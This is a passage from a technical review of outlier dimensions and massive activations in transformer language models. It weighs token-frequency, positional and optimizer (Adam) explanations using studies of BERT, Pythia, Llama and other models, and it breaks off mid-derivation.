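# Token frequency, training data and the optimizer as causes of outlier dimensions in transformers

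## Outlier dimensions and the two explanations for them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns every piece of text into a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. In a trained transformer, a few positions in that list hold far larger values than the rest for almost any text. These positions are called outlier dimensions. BERT-base, a language model Google released in 2018, has 768 positions, with two clear outliers at positions 308 and 381.

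Outlier dimensions cause trouble mainly in quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits to save memory and time. One very large value stretches the range the bits must cover, so the small values around it round to nearly the same number. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, trained a 125-million-parameter model with standard settings and then quantized it to 8 bits. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 16.0 to about 63.

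Some researchers attribute outliers to the training text, in which a few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, are very common and most others are rare. Others attribute them to Adam, the rule that many developers use to adjust a model's weights during training. They disagree partly because papers use "outlier" for at least three different things.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, and this vector is the start of the token's residual stream, also called its hidden state. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one such step as

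$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(H_i))$$

Here $H_i$ holds the vectors of all tokens before block i, and $F_i$ is either an attention block, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block only adds to the stream, so a large value from an early block stays there until a later block adds its opposite. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 such blocks, the fourth block adds the most extreme values and the 62nd cancels them.

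Norm stands for a normalization layer, which brings each token's vector to a standard size. The common version, LayerNorm, computes for each coordinate j

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's own d coordinates. The multiplier $\gamma_j$ is the per-channel gain and $\beta_j$ is a bias; the model learns one of each for every coordinate. RMSNorm, the version in the Llama models, leaves out the mean and the bias but keeps the gain. Placement matters too. BERT normalizes after adding, so its gains act directly on the residual stream. Most recent models are "pre-norm": they normalize only the copy that a block reads, and the stream itself keeps whatever size it has reached.

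In an attention block, each head scores the tokens that a given token can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. GPT-style models add a causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. When none of the available tokens is relevant, the weights must still sum to 1, and the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists the usual sinks: in BERT, the special markers [CLS] and [SEP]; in GPT-style models, the first token, strong delimiters such as the full stop, and words with little meaning of their own.

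### Three meanings of "outlier"

The first meaning concerns learned parameters. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) picked out the coordinates where both the gain and the bias of BERT's output LayerNorms lay at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean, in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, these were positions 308 and 381. Setting the 48 parameters at those positions to zero, out of 110 million in the model, raised the cross-entropy loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 ordinary parameters raised it only to 2.31. Kovaleva and colleagues had to adjust the rule from model to model, and lowered the threshold to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) also required that removing the coordinate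 do at least five times the usual damage to accuracy on a language-understanding task.

A gain is a fixed number that does not depend on the input text. In the second meaning, an outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are large for most tokens. The term has this meaning from here on, unless a study defines it differently. The best-known rule, from Tim Dettmers and colleagues in *LLM.int8()* (2022), requires a coordinate to reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of positions in the text, which is far less than most positions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) set a stricter bar in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They ranked all values in a layer by size and required a coordinate's median to fall in the top 1%, so that it is extreme for at least half of the inputs. In the last layers of eight models,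 each with 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates, they found between 4 and 36 outlier dimensions.

The number of outlier dimensions found depends a good deal on the criterion used, and fixed thresholds don't transfer well between models. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian and colleagues applied the Dettmers rule to their own 6-billion-parameter models and found no outlier dimensions. When they lowered the threshold to 4.2, most of the models still had none.

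The third phenomenon is massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a single value, at one token and one coordinate, that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. For a short sentence in Llama 2 7B, they found at most four among some 40,000 values. These were all in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. The largest was about 2,000, and the median was 0.2.

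Sun and colleagues also ran the Dettmers rule on two Llama 2 models, where it picked out 10 coordinates in one and 25 in the other. None of them carried a massive activation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports an even clearer separation in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has no massive activations but still has coordinates that are large across tokens. GPT-OSS has a built-in substitute for attention sinks. The separation is less clear in GPT-2, where Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found coordinates that are large at every position and largest at the first.

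Outliers can also be classified by where they occur. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outliers in activations, weights and attention, using a threshold of 1,000 times the relevant average for each. Its activation outliers are close to massive activations, so we can learn little from them about coordinates that are moderately large everywhere.

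### Why it matters that outliers lie on axes

Suppose every token's vector in a residual stream with 1,024 coordinates contains the same added component, of length 100. If the component points along an axis, it adds 100 to one coordinate and nothing to the others. If it points in a random direction, the squares of its coordinates must still sum to 10,000, so it changes a typical coordinate by 100/√1,024, or about 3. The component's length and the distances between tokens are the same in both cases, but only the first case produces an outlier dimension.

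*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) shows that a large feature is not enough to explain outlier dimensions. Nearly everything in a transformer would work equally well in rotated coordinates, so a large feature should be spread across many coordinates. If it isn't, the model has a privileged basis, meaning that individual coordinates behave differently from random directions.

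More recent work finds that this holds to a degree for coordinates in general. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched coordinates between pairs of 12 language models by how the coordinates respond to the same sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. This small gap appeared in every pair of models.

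Two statistics measure how far the coordinates depart from equal treatment, and both go by the name kurtosis. Per-token kurtosis looks at one token's vector x and asks how heavy-tailed its coordinates are:

$$\kappa_{\text{token}} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Researchers then average the kurtosis over tokens. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, and so do the coordinates of a vector that points in a random direction. A value well above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis, but as Elhage and colleagues note, a value of 3 does not rule one out.

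Channel kurtosis, from He and colleagues, first computes the typical size of each coordinate over n tokens and then asks how unequal those sizes are:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha} x_{\alpha j}^2}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{channel}} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

It runs from 1, when all coordinates are equally large on average, up to d, when one dominates completely.

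Values of one measure cannot be compared with values of the other. The table gives both for the 1,024-coordinate vector above, with random noise of size 1 added to every coordinate.

| Where the component of length 100 lies | Per-token kurtosis (average) | Channel kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| On the same coordinate for every token | about 840 | about 840 |
| In the same random direction for every token | about 3 | about 2.6 |
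| On a different coordinate for each token | about 840 | about 1 |
| On one coordinate, at one token in 1,000 | about 3.8 | about 1.1 |

The last row is a weak version of a massive activation, and it barely shows up in either average. Kaul and colleagues therefore report the first token separately. In their standard 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2, per-token kurtosis was about 1,657 at the first token and 352 at the other positions.

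### How SGD and Adam update the weights

Training repeats one step many times. The program computes the gradient g, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the model's error would grow, and then moves the weights the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this directly, with a learning rate η:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

Adam keeps two running averages for every single weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares:

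$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Typical settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so it moves both weights by about the learning rate, η. Adam is called an adaptive optimizer because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately, in the coordinates the program stores. It estimates typical size by squaring the gradient's entries, and squaring them before a rotation gives a different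 result from squaring them after. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that, for this reason, SGD's path rotates with the weights but Adam's does not.

### Token frequency skew

*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) reports token counts for FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, split into 10.26 billion tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. The 30 most common entries account for a third of the tokens, the next 1,215 for another third, and the remaining 49,059 for the last third. On average, each of the 30 most common entries occurs about 114 million times and each of the 49,059 rarest about 70,000 times, a ratio of roughly 1,600 to 1.

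The skew gives a model an easy way to lower its error, which is to favor common words regardless of context. In the encyclopedia text that Macocco and colleagues used, "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the tokens to predict. Frequency also determines how often training updates each token's own weights, and SGD and Adam respond differently to this imbalance.

### Four questions in place of one

"What causes outliers?" runs together several things that could have separate causes.

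- Does a large shared component exist? Take the average of all tokens' vectors in a layer. If that average is long compared with the differences between tokens, the tokens share a component. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts how researchers first thought that the vectors in a model's vocabulary table crowd into a narrow cone, until Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that they spread out almost evenly around a centre that has itself moved away from zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) describes a similar drift in hidden states and argues that the resulting crowding in one direction is inherent to self-attention, which is part of the architecture.
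- Is the component concentrated on one coordinate, or on a few? It could be just as long and lie in a random direction, as in the table's second row.
- Which coordinate is it? Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published copies of BERT-base, identical in design, have their outliers at different positions and with opposite signs. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, held data and architecture fixed and changed only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The three largest coordinates at the attention sink were 357, 130 and 966 in one run of the model Pythia-410m and 110, 345 and 27 in another.
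- Which tokens carry it? An outlier dimension is large for most tokens, though not equally so, and massive activations appear at very few. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only at the first token in Llama 2 13B, but also at delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral-8x7B.

### The data account, the optimizer account and a division of labour

The data explanation holds that the shared component exists because the statistics of text make it useful. Puccetti and colleagues link outlier dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training data, and suggest that future training methods should take the skewed distribution into account. They look mainly at the tokens a model reads. Macocco and colleagues look at the tokens it predicts, and regard outlier dimensions as a specialized mechanism for favouring common words. The tokens that carry the shared component most strongly are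 frequent words, delimiters and first tokens, all of which have a special place in the text. Reserving a coordinate for frequency would be convenient, but token counts alone don't explain why the component should be concentrated on a coordinate axis. They also don't explain why it would be coordinate 308 rather than 309, so on this account the choice is random.

The optimizer account starts from the concentration of outliers in a few coordinates. Elhage et al. ruled out other causes and tentatively attributed this to Adam's separate scaling of every weight. Kaul et al. call adaptive optimizers the main contributor to outlier activations and suspect that the affected coordinates correspond to nothing meaningful in the input. He et al. attribute the outliers to the combination of adaptive optimizers with pre-norm layers. In the strongest form of this account, Adam causes both the size of the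 outliers and their alignment with individual coordinates, and it may also cause the component that the vectors share. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces the common shift of the vocabulary vectors to Adam's running average of squared gradients. Which coordinate grows depends on the random starting weights. Which tokens carry the largest values needs a separate explanation, and Kaul et al. attribute the strong attention to the first token to softmax and the causal mask.

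In the third account, text and attention create a large shared component and determine which tokens carry it, Adam aligns that component with a coordinate, and the seed determines which coordinate. Elhage and colleagues had already separated the question of what the large features represent from the question of why they align with axes. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to quantize, divides the causes slightly differently. It treats the dominant directions in a model's weights as meaningful and their extreme magnitudes as mostly a by-product of optimization. It therefore attributes size mainly to the optimizer, while the third account attributes it to the data.

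Suppose someone trains the same model twice on the same text, once with Adam and once with SGD, and both runs learn equally well. If the data account is right, both models will have outlier dimensions. If either of the other two accounts is right, only the Adam model will have them, and per-token kurtosis in the SGD model will be near 3. Distinguishing those two accounts requires measuring the average vector. If it is still long under SGD but spread over all the coordinates, then something else created the vector and the optimizer only determined its direction.

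## Token frequency and outlier dimensions in trained models

Most of the evidence for token frequency as a cause comes from models that were already trained. Researchers run text through such a model and compare the values in its outlier dimensions with word counts. Then they set those dimensions to zero and see what the model can no longer do. Puccetti and colleagues did this for BERT in 2022, and Macocco and colleagues did it for eight newer models in 2025. Both groups linked outlier dimensions to common tokens, but zeroing the dimensions made BERT predict common tokens more often and most of the newer models predict them less often.

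### Dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT

Puccetti and colleagues ran a standard set of Wikipedia articles through BERT-base and recorded the values at coordinates 308 and 381 for every token in every layer. They estimated each token's frequency in BERT's training text from a collection of books and a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, then computed the Pearson correlation between frequency and the recorded values. This correlation is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. The highest correlation was about 0.5, far above that for random coordinates.

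A correlation of 0.5 means that frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the values. It doesn't show that the coordinate's values track frequency across the whole vocabulary. Every occurrence of a token counts separately in the correlation, and the ten most frequent tokens make up 23 to 25% of a corpus, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). The correlation could be about the same if BERT only treated a few function words and punctuation marks differently from everything else.

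The two coordinates' correlations with token frequency follow different patterns across BERT's 12 layers. For coordinate 381, the correlation is near zero in the first and last layers and peaks in layers 4 to 6, where deleting the coordinate also does the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and fades later, but deleting the coordinate hurts masked-word prediction most in layers 10 and 11. A strong correlation with frequency therefore does not reliably show how much BERT depends on a coordinate in a given layer. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 resembles 381 and coordinate 77 resembles 308.

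Puccetti and colleagues repeated the analysis without BERT's special tokens, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Those tokens could have produced the correlation by themselves. Every input starts with [CLS] and ends with [SEP], so both are very frequent, and they also have fixed positions and a special role. Fine-tuning, which is further training on one task, lowered the peak correlation from 0.5 to 0.3.

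### Vertical attention and the damage from deletion

An attention map has a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. In BERT, some columns stand out from top to bottom because almost every token attends to the same token, usually [CLS], [SEP] or a punctuation mark. This "vertical" pattern is what an attention sink looks like on the map.

When Puccetti and colleagues deleted both outlier dimensions, the vertical bars disappeared from the tenth layer's attention maps for an example text. To check whether the link to attention held beyond that example, they measured the average attention each token received in each head across 1,500 sequences. Tokens with high values in dimension 308 or 381 tended to receive more attention in most layers, although the correlation was negative in some of the first and last layers. For random dimensions, the correlation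 was about zero. The general pattern remained when they excluded special tokens, but it was less consistent across heads.

The damage to BERT's performance was severe. Puccetti and colleagues tested the model mainly on MNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The figures are averages over five fine-tuned copies of BERT-base.

| Coordinates deleted | Accuracy on MNLI (%) |
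|---|---|
| None | 84.5 |
| Two random ones | 84.5 |
| 308 | 81.4 |
| 381 | 73.2 |
| 308 and 381 | 58.4 |

RoBERTa-base's accuracy fell even further, from 87.6% to 44.9%, where guessing would give about 33%. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that the models fail because they can no longer focus on the special tokens.

They also gave BERT 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia with 15% of the tokens masked. Without its outlier dimensions, BERT predicted very common tokens more often and rare tokens less often. In RoBERTa, much of the change came from one special token that marks the end of a text.

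### The competing explanation from position

[CLS] is both very frequent and always first, so frequency and position are hard to separate in BERT. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, argued that position causes the outliers. In BERT and RoBERTa, a token's starting vector is a sum that includes a learned vector for its position, and they found the outliers already present in those position vectors. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 has the largest value in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth position onwards. In BERT, only the vector for the first position has such an outlier, at coordinate 557, and they think the normalization layers spread it to all other tokens.

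RoBERTa's outliers in this study, dimensions 77 and 588, are the ones that Puccetti and colleagues examined. The BERT outliers differ from theirs, possibly because published copies of BERT-base have outliers at different coordinates.

Luo and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector. They measured each coordinate's contribution as its value times its weight in the classifier, ignoring signs, and the outliers contributed most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure favors coordinates with very large values.

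Their better evidence comes from training RoBERTa-base from scratch on Wikipedia twice, once with position vectors and once without. The normal model developed an outlier at coordinate 81, which held the largest value in 83% of all token vectors. The model without position vectors had no outliers, but it had also barely learned the task. Its perplexity was 354, against 4.3 for the normal model, because an encoder like RoBERTa has no information about word order without position vectors.

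The experiment is also hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on token frequency. Both models were trained on the same text, with the same skewed token frequencies. The model that ignores word order could still learn which words are common, but it developed no outliers. Skewed frequencies are therefore not sufficient to produce them, at least in a model that learns little else. Adam is not sufficient either, since Luo and colleagues used it to train both models.

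Kovaleva and colleagues found evidence against position as the source of the outliers. When they set selected weights in BERT's input vectors to zero, including those for position, the outliers still appeared in later layers. Puccetti and colleagues expected an effect of position to be strongest in the early layers. In each model, one outlier matters most in the early layers and the other in the late layers, so they concluded that both mechanisms may play a role.

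Newer models such as Llama, Mistral and Pythia have outlier dimensions even though they handle position inside attention and add no position vector to the residual stream. Learned position vectors therefore cannot be the general cause of outlier dimensions, though they may have shaped those in BERT and RoBERTa.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer of newer models

Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer, where a model turns a vector into a prediction. They took 50,000 passages of 101 words from Wikipedia and had each model predict the next token from the first 100 words. They required an outlier dimension's median to fall in the top 1% of values. The dimensions that met this requirement averaged at least eight standard deviations above the mean in every model. Most of them were not outliers in earlier layers, unlike BERT's dimension 308, which stands out in most layers.

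| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, outliers deleted (%) | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-8b | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13b | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
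| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12b | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

(The text of the paper gives 36 as the highest number of outlier dimensions, but its results list 38 for Qwen-14b.)

Deleting an equal number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, deleting the outliers made the predictions less accurate and more varied. In the reverse test, Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions and deleted the other 5,084 coordinates. The model then predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for another 5,015. Its predictions were correct 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept 36 random coordinates instead.

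To see how this works, consider the model's final step. It has an unembedding matrix, a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the final vector c by the row $u_t$ to get a score for token t, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the logit is a sum over coordinates, Macocco and colleagues could split it into the part from the set O of outlier dimensions and the part from all the others:

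$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i\,u_{ti} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i\,u_{ti}$$

Pythia's outlier dimensions favour "the" whether or not it is plausible in context. When the model predicts "States", correctly or not, they still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". An extra 5 multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150 relative to a token that gets nothing from these dimensions. The model still predicts "States" because the other coordinates add even more to the logit of "States". The outlier dimensions thus constantly push towards common tokens, and the rest of the vector has to outweigh that push for the model to predict a less common one.

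Since the push hardly depends on the input, Macocco and colleagues looked for fixed weights that could produce it. They broke down the matrix through which the last feed-forward block writes to the residual stream into its main output directions. In the second strongest direction, 43 of Pythia's coordinates were more than three standard deviations from the mean, and 25 of these were outlier dimensions. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. In the final normalization layer, 16 of the 52 most extreme gains and 20 of the 39 most extreme biases also belonged to outlier dimensions. The sources vary by model. The push seems to come from the feed-forward block alone in Llama-8b and mainly from the gains in StableLM-12b.

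### Three models that do not fit

OPT-13b and Gemma-9b have few outlier dimensions, and deleting them lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The combined contribution of these dimensions to the logits is close to zero, even for the tokens they appear to promote. With only its four outlier dimensions left, OPT predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages, which looks more like a default than a useful prediction. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the outliers in these two models may have another function, perhaps related to attention sinks. Of the eight models, only these two use the same table for input and output tokens, but two cases are too few to tell whether that matters.

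StableLM-12b loses 19 points of accuracy without its outlier dimensions, but its predictions, unusually, become much less varied and lean further towards common tokens. A large outlier dimension therefore doesn't have to favour frequent tokens, and a model can favour them without using outlier dimensions.

### When the outlier dimensions appear in training

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of training, so Macocco and colleagues could repeat their measurements over time.

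| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, outliers deleted (%) | Distinct tokens predicted, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 667 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 5,168 |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 6,071 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4 | 30.7 | 6,472 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6 | 34.3 | 6,965 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1 | 35.7 | 7,346 |
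| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 |

Pythia learns to favour common tokens before it has outlier dimensions that could cause this. At step 500, it already predicts words such as "the", "and" and "of" more often than they occur, but it has only one outlier dimension, and deleting it changes nothing. By step 3,000 there are 22, but deleting them lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. The model comes to depend on them later, and which coordinates are outliers keeps changing for a long time.

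How it does so at step 500 is less clear, but Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) offer a likely answer in *The Direction of Ignorance*. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, they found a single direction in the space of final vectors that encodes token frequencies. A vector pointing that way would make the model predict each token about as often as it occurs in the training text. In Pythia, this direction forms within the first few hundred steps.

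Their method, a linear regression on the unembedding matrix, would find the direction equally well after any rotation of the coordinates. It can therefore show that a model stores frequency along a direction, but not that the direction lies on a few coordinates. Liu and colleagues suggest that the direction partly explains why a few dimensions dominate comparisons between vectors, but something else would still have to explain why it is concentrated in a few dimensions.

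Liu and colleagues also found that models rely on this direction less as the context becomes more informative. Llama models rely on it heavily at the start of a passage and much less after some coherent text, but they keep relying on it if the words are in random order. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effect even becomes slightly negative for common tokens. Liu and colleagues measured the whole vector, whereas the constant push that Macocco and colleagues found comes from the outlier dimensions alone. The two results are consistent if the other coordinates increasingly cancel that push as the context grows.

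Some neurons in the feed-forward blocks shift predictions towards or away from token frequencies, and they may also be part of this mechanism. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues call them token frequency neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Macocco and colleagues ask whether these neurons belong to the same mechanism as the outlier dimensions, and Liu and colleagues argue that such neurons work by writing to the frequency direction.

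### Why deletion has opposite effects

The two main studies conflict less than they appear to. One concerns the frequency of input tokens and the other the frequency of output tokens, so both correlations can hold. The deletion results are harder to reconcile, because in both studies they are about the effect on the model's predictions.

Macocco and colleagues point to the type of model and the definition of an outlier as possible reasons their results differ from those for BERT. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole text and fills in masked words, while their eight models are decoders, which predict the next token from the earlier ones. Where the coordinates were deleted probably matters more. Puccetti and colleagues deleted them in all 12 layers of BERT, so each later layer received damaged input. Kovaleva and colleagues found that deleting them in the last layer alone did not disrupt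 BERT, and that the loss grew as they included more earlier layers. Macocco and colleagues changed only the final vector, after all other computation was complete.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, located much of BERT's and GPT-2's preference for common words in the biases of the last normalization layer before the output. When they removed these biases, the gap between BERT-base's average predictions and the word frequencies of its training text rose from 0.20 to 0.39. In the smallest GPT-2 the gap rose from 0.14 to 0.83, but in the largest only to 0.17.

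In BERT, this normalization layer belongs to a separate prediction head after the 12 layers. Deleting coordinates in those layers therefore damages the information about context but not the preference for common words, so BERT's predictions rely more on that preference. In a decoder such as Pythia, the final vector already includes the biases, and setting its outlier dimensions to zero removes part of the preference. This explanation fits both results, but nobody seems to have tested it directly, and Kobayashi and colleagues used a different version of BERT from Puccetti and colleagues.

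Other kinds of damage also shift models toward common tokens. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes small sets of weights that are essential for predicting the next token from the current one. Removing them makes models produce incoherent text that repeats a single frequent token, while removing the same number of random weights has almost no effect. BERT's shift to common tokens may therefore be weak evidence about outlier dimensions in particular.

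The type of model cannot be the whole explanation, because StableLM-12b is a decoder but shifted towards common tokens, as BERT did. Macocco and colleagues applied the same definition and the same deletion to it as to the others.

### What an outlier is used for and what produced it

These experiments give good evidence of how trained models use outlier dimensions. Five of the eight decoders use their last-layer outlier dimensions to favour common tokens, and BERT and RoBERTa rely on theirs to attend to special tokens and punctuation. The experiments do not show why training produced the outliers.

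Examining a finished model, or deleting an outlier coordinate from it, may not reveal whether token frequency caused the coordinate to grow. If a quirk of the optimizer made a coordinate large for every token, its value would be nearly constant. The model could then multiply that value by a different weight for each token in the vocabulary, raising or lowering the token's logit by a fixed amount. The most useful fixed amounts are those that match token frequencies, so training would adjust the weights until the coordinate favoured common tokens. If the coordinate had instead grown because favouring common tokens lowered the error, the finished model would look the same, and deleting the coordinate would have the same effects.

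Deleting outliers also reveals little about whether a model had to have them. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then deleted both outliers, accuracy fell by 27.9 points, but it fell by only 1.4 when they deleted the outliers before fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues removed the outliers from finished token vectors and trained new classifiers on what remained, and accuracy at judging film reviews barely changed. A trained network breaks when it loses a coordinate that its other weights depend on, but more training can adjust those weights to work without it.

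Common tokens are also mostly short, have little meaning of their own and occur in almost any context, so a correlation with frequency may reflect these or other differences from rare tokens. Puccetti and colleagues say they cannot exclude such factors, which is why they also retrained small BERT models on altered text. In Pythia, a preference for common tokens is present at step 500 and outlier dimensions appear at step 3,000, so the outlier dimensions cannot have caused that early preference. The preference could cause the outlier dimensions, or training could produce it sooner without one causing the other. Macocco and colleagues followed only one training run, with one text and one optimizer, so their measurements cannot show which explanation is right.

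## Why first tokens and delimiters carry the largest activations

Massive activations appear at only a few tokens in each text, such as the first token and full stops. Full stops are very frequent, but they also separate sentences and have little meaning of their own. The first token has a unique position, and in many models it is a beginning-of-sequence token, which is also frequent. Frequency, position and role could each explain why these tokens carry the largest values, and distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments that vary one factor without the others.

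### Which tokens carry massive activations

In the first description of the phenomenon, Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| Only the first token | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| The first token and the first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
| The first token, delimiters, and some words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

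Apart from the first token, these tokens are all very common, as the frequency explanation predicts. But frequency does not explain where in a text they carry massive activations. A passage of 4,096 tokens contains many full stops, but Llama 2 7B has massive activations only at the first. In Mixtral, the affected tokens are mostly near the start of the passage, although "and" and "of" occur throughout. The token "2" has them in some models, but only in certain contexts, such as dates.

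A special starting token isn't necessary either. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that Sun, Chen and colleagues left out the beginning-of-sequence token by default. The first token in Sun and Chen's tests was therefore whatever the text started with.

### Almost any token will do in first position

Sun, Canziani and colleagues directly separated the effects of position and frequency. They call a token with massive activations a spike token, and they checked which tokens in a model's vocabulary become spike tokens when placed first in the input.

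| Model | Vocabulary entries | Share that spike in first position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 99.65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 99.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 99.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 98.40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 98.40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 99.93 |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 99.93 |

In these seven models, a token's position affects whether it spikes far more than its frequency does. Tokens that spike in first position rarely spike later in a text. Most vocabulary entries are rare, so a rare token in first position almost always spikes, while a common word later in the text usually doesn't.

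The few exceptions are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their vectors in the vocabulary table are still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them. Frequency therefore matters only in that a token has to occur often enough in training for its vector to move away from those values.

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that Mistral-7B's first token does not spike if it is an ordinary word, which conflicts with the grouping by Sun, Chen and colleagues. The first full stop spikes instead. When they put the beginning-of-sequence token at the start, that token spiked and the full stop no longer did. When they inserted it after the full stop, both spiked. Llama 2 models responded to the first position, not to the beginning-of-sequence token itself. The spike therefore depends on position in some models and on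 the particular token in others. In Mistral, whether a full stop spikes also depends on what comes before it, even though its frequency in the training data stays the same.

### How the first token gets its massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the process through the early layers of Llama 2 7B. Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, and softmax gives it a weight of exactly 1. Each head then multiplies the token's normalized vector $\tilde h_1$ by two fixed matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the block adds up the results:

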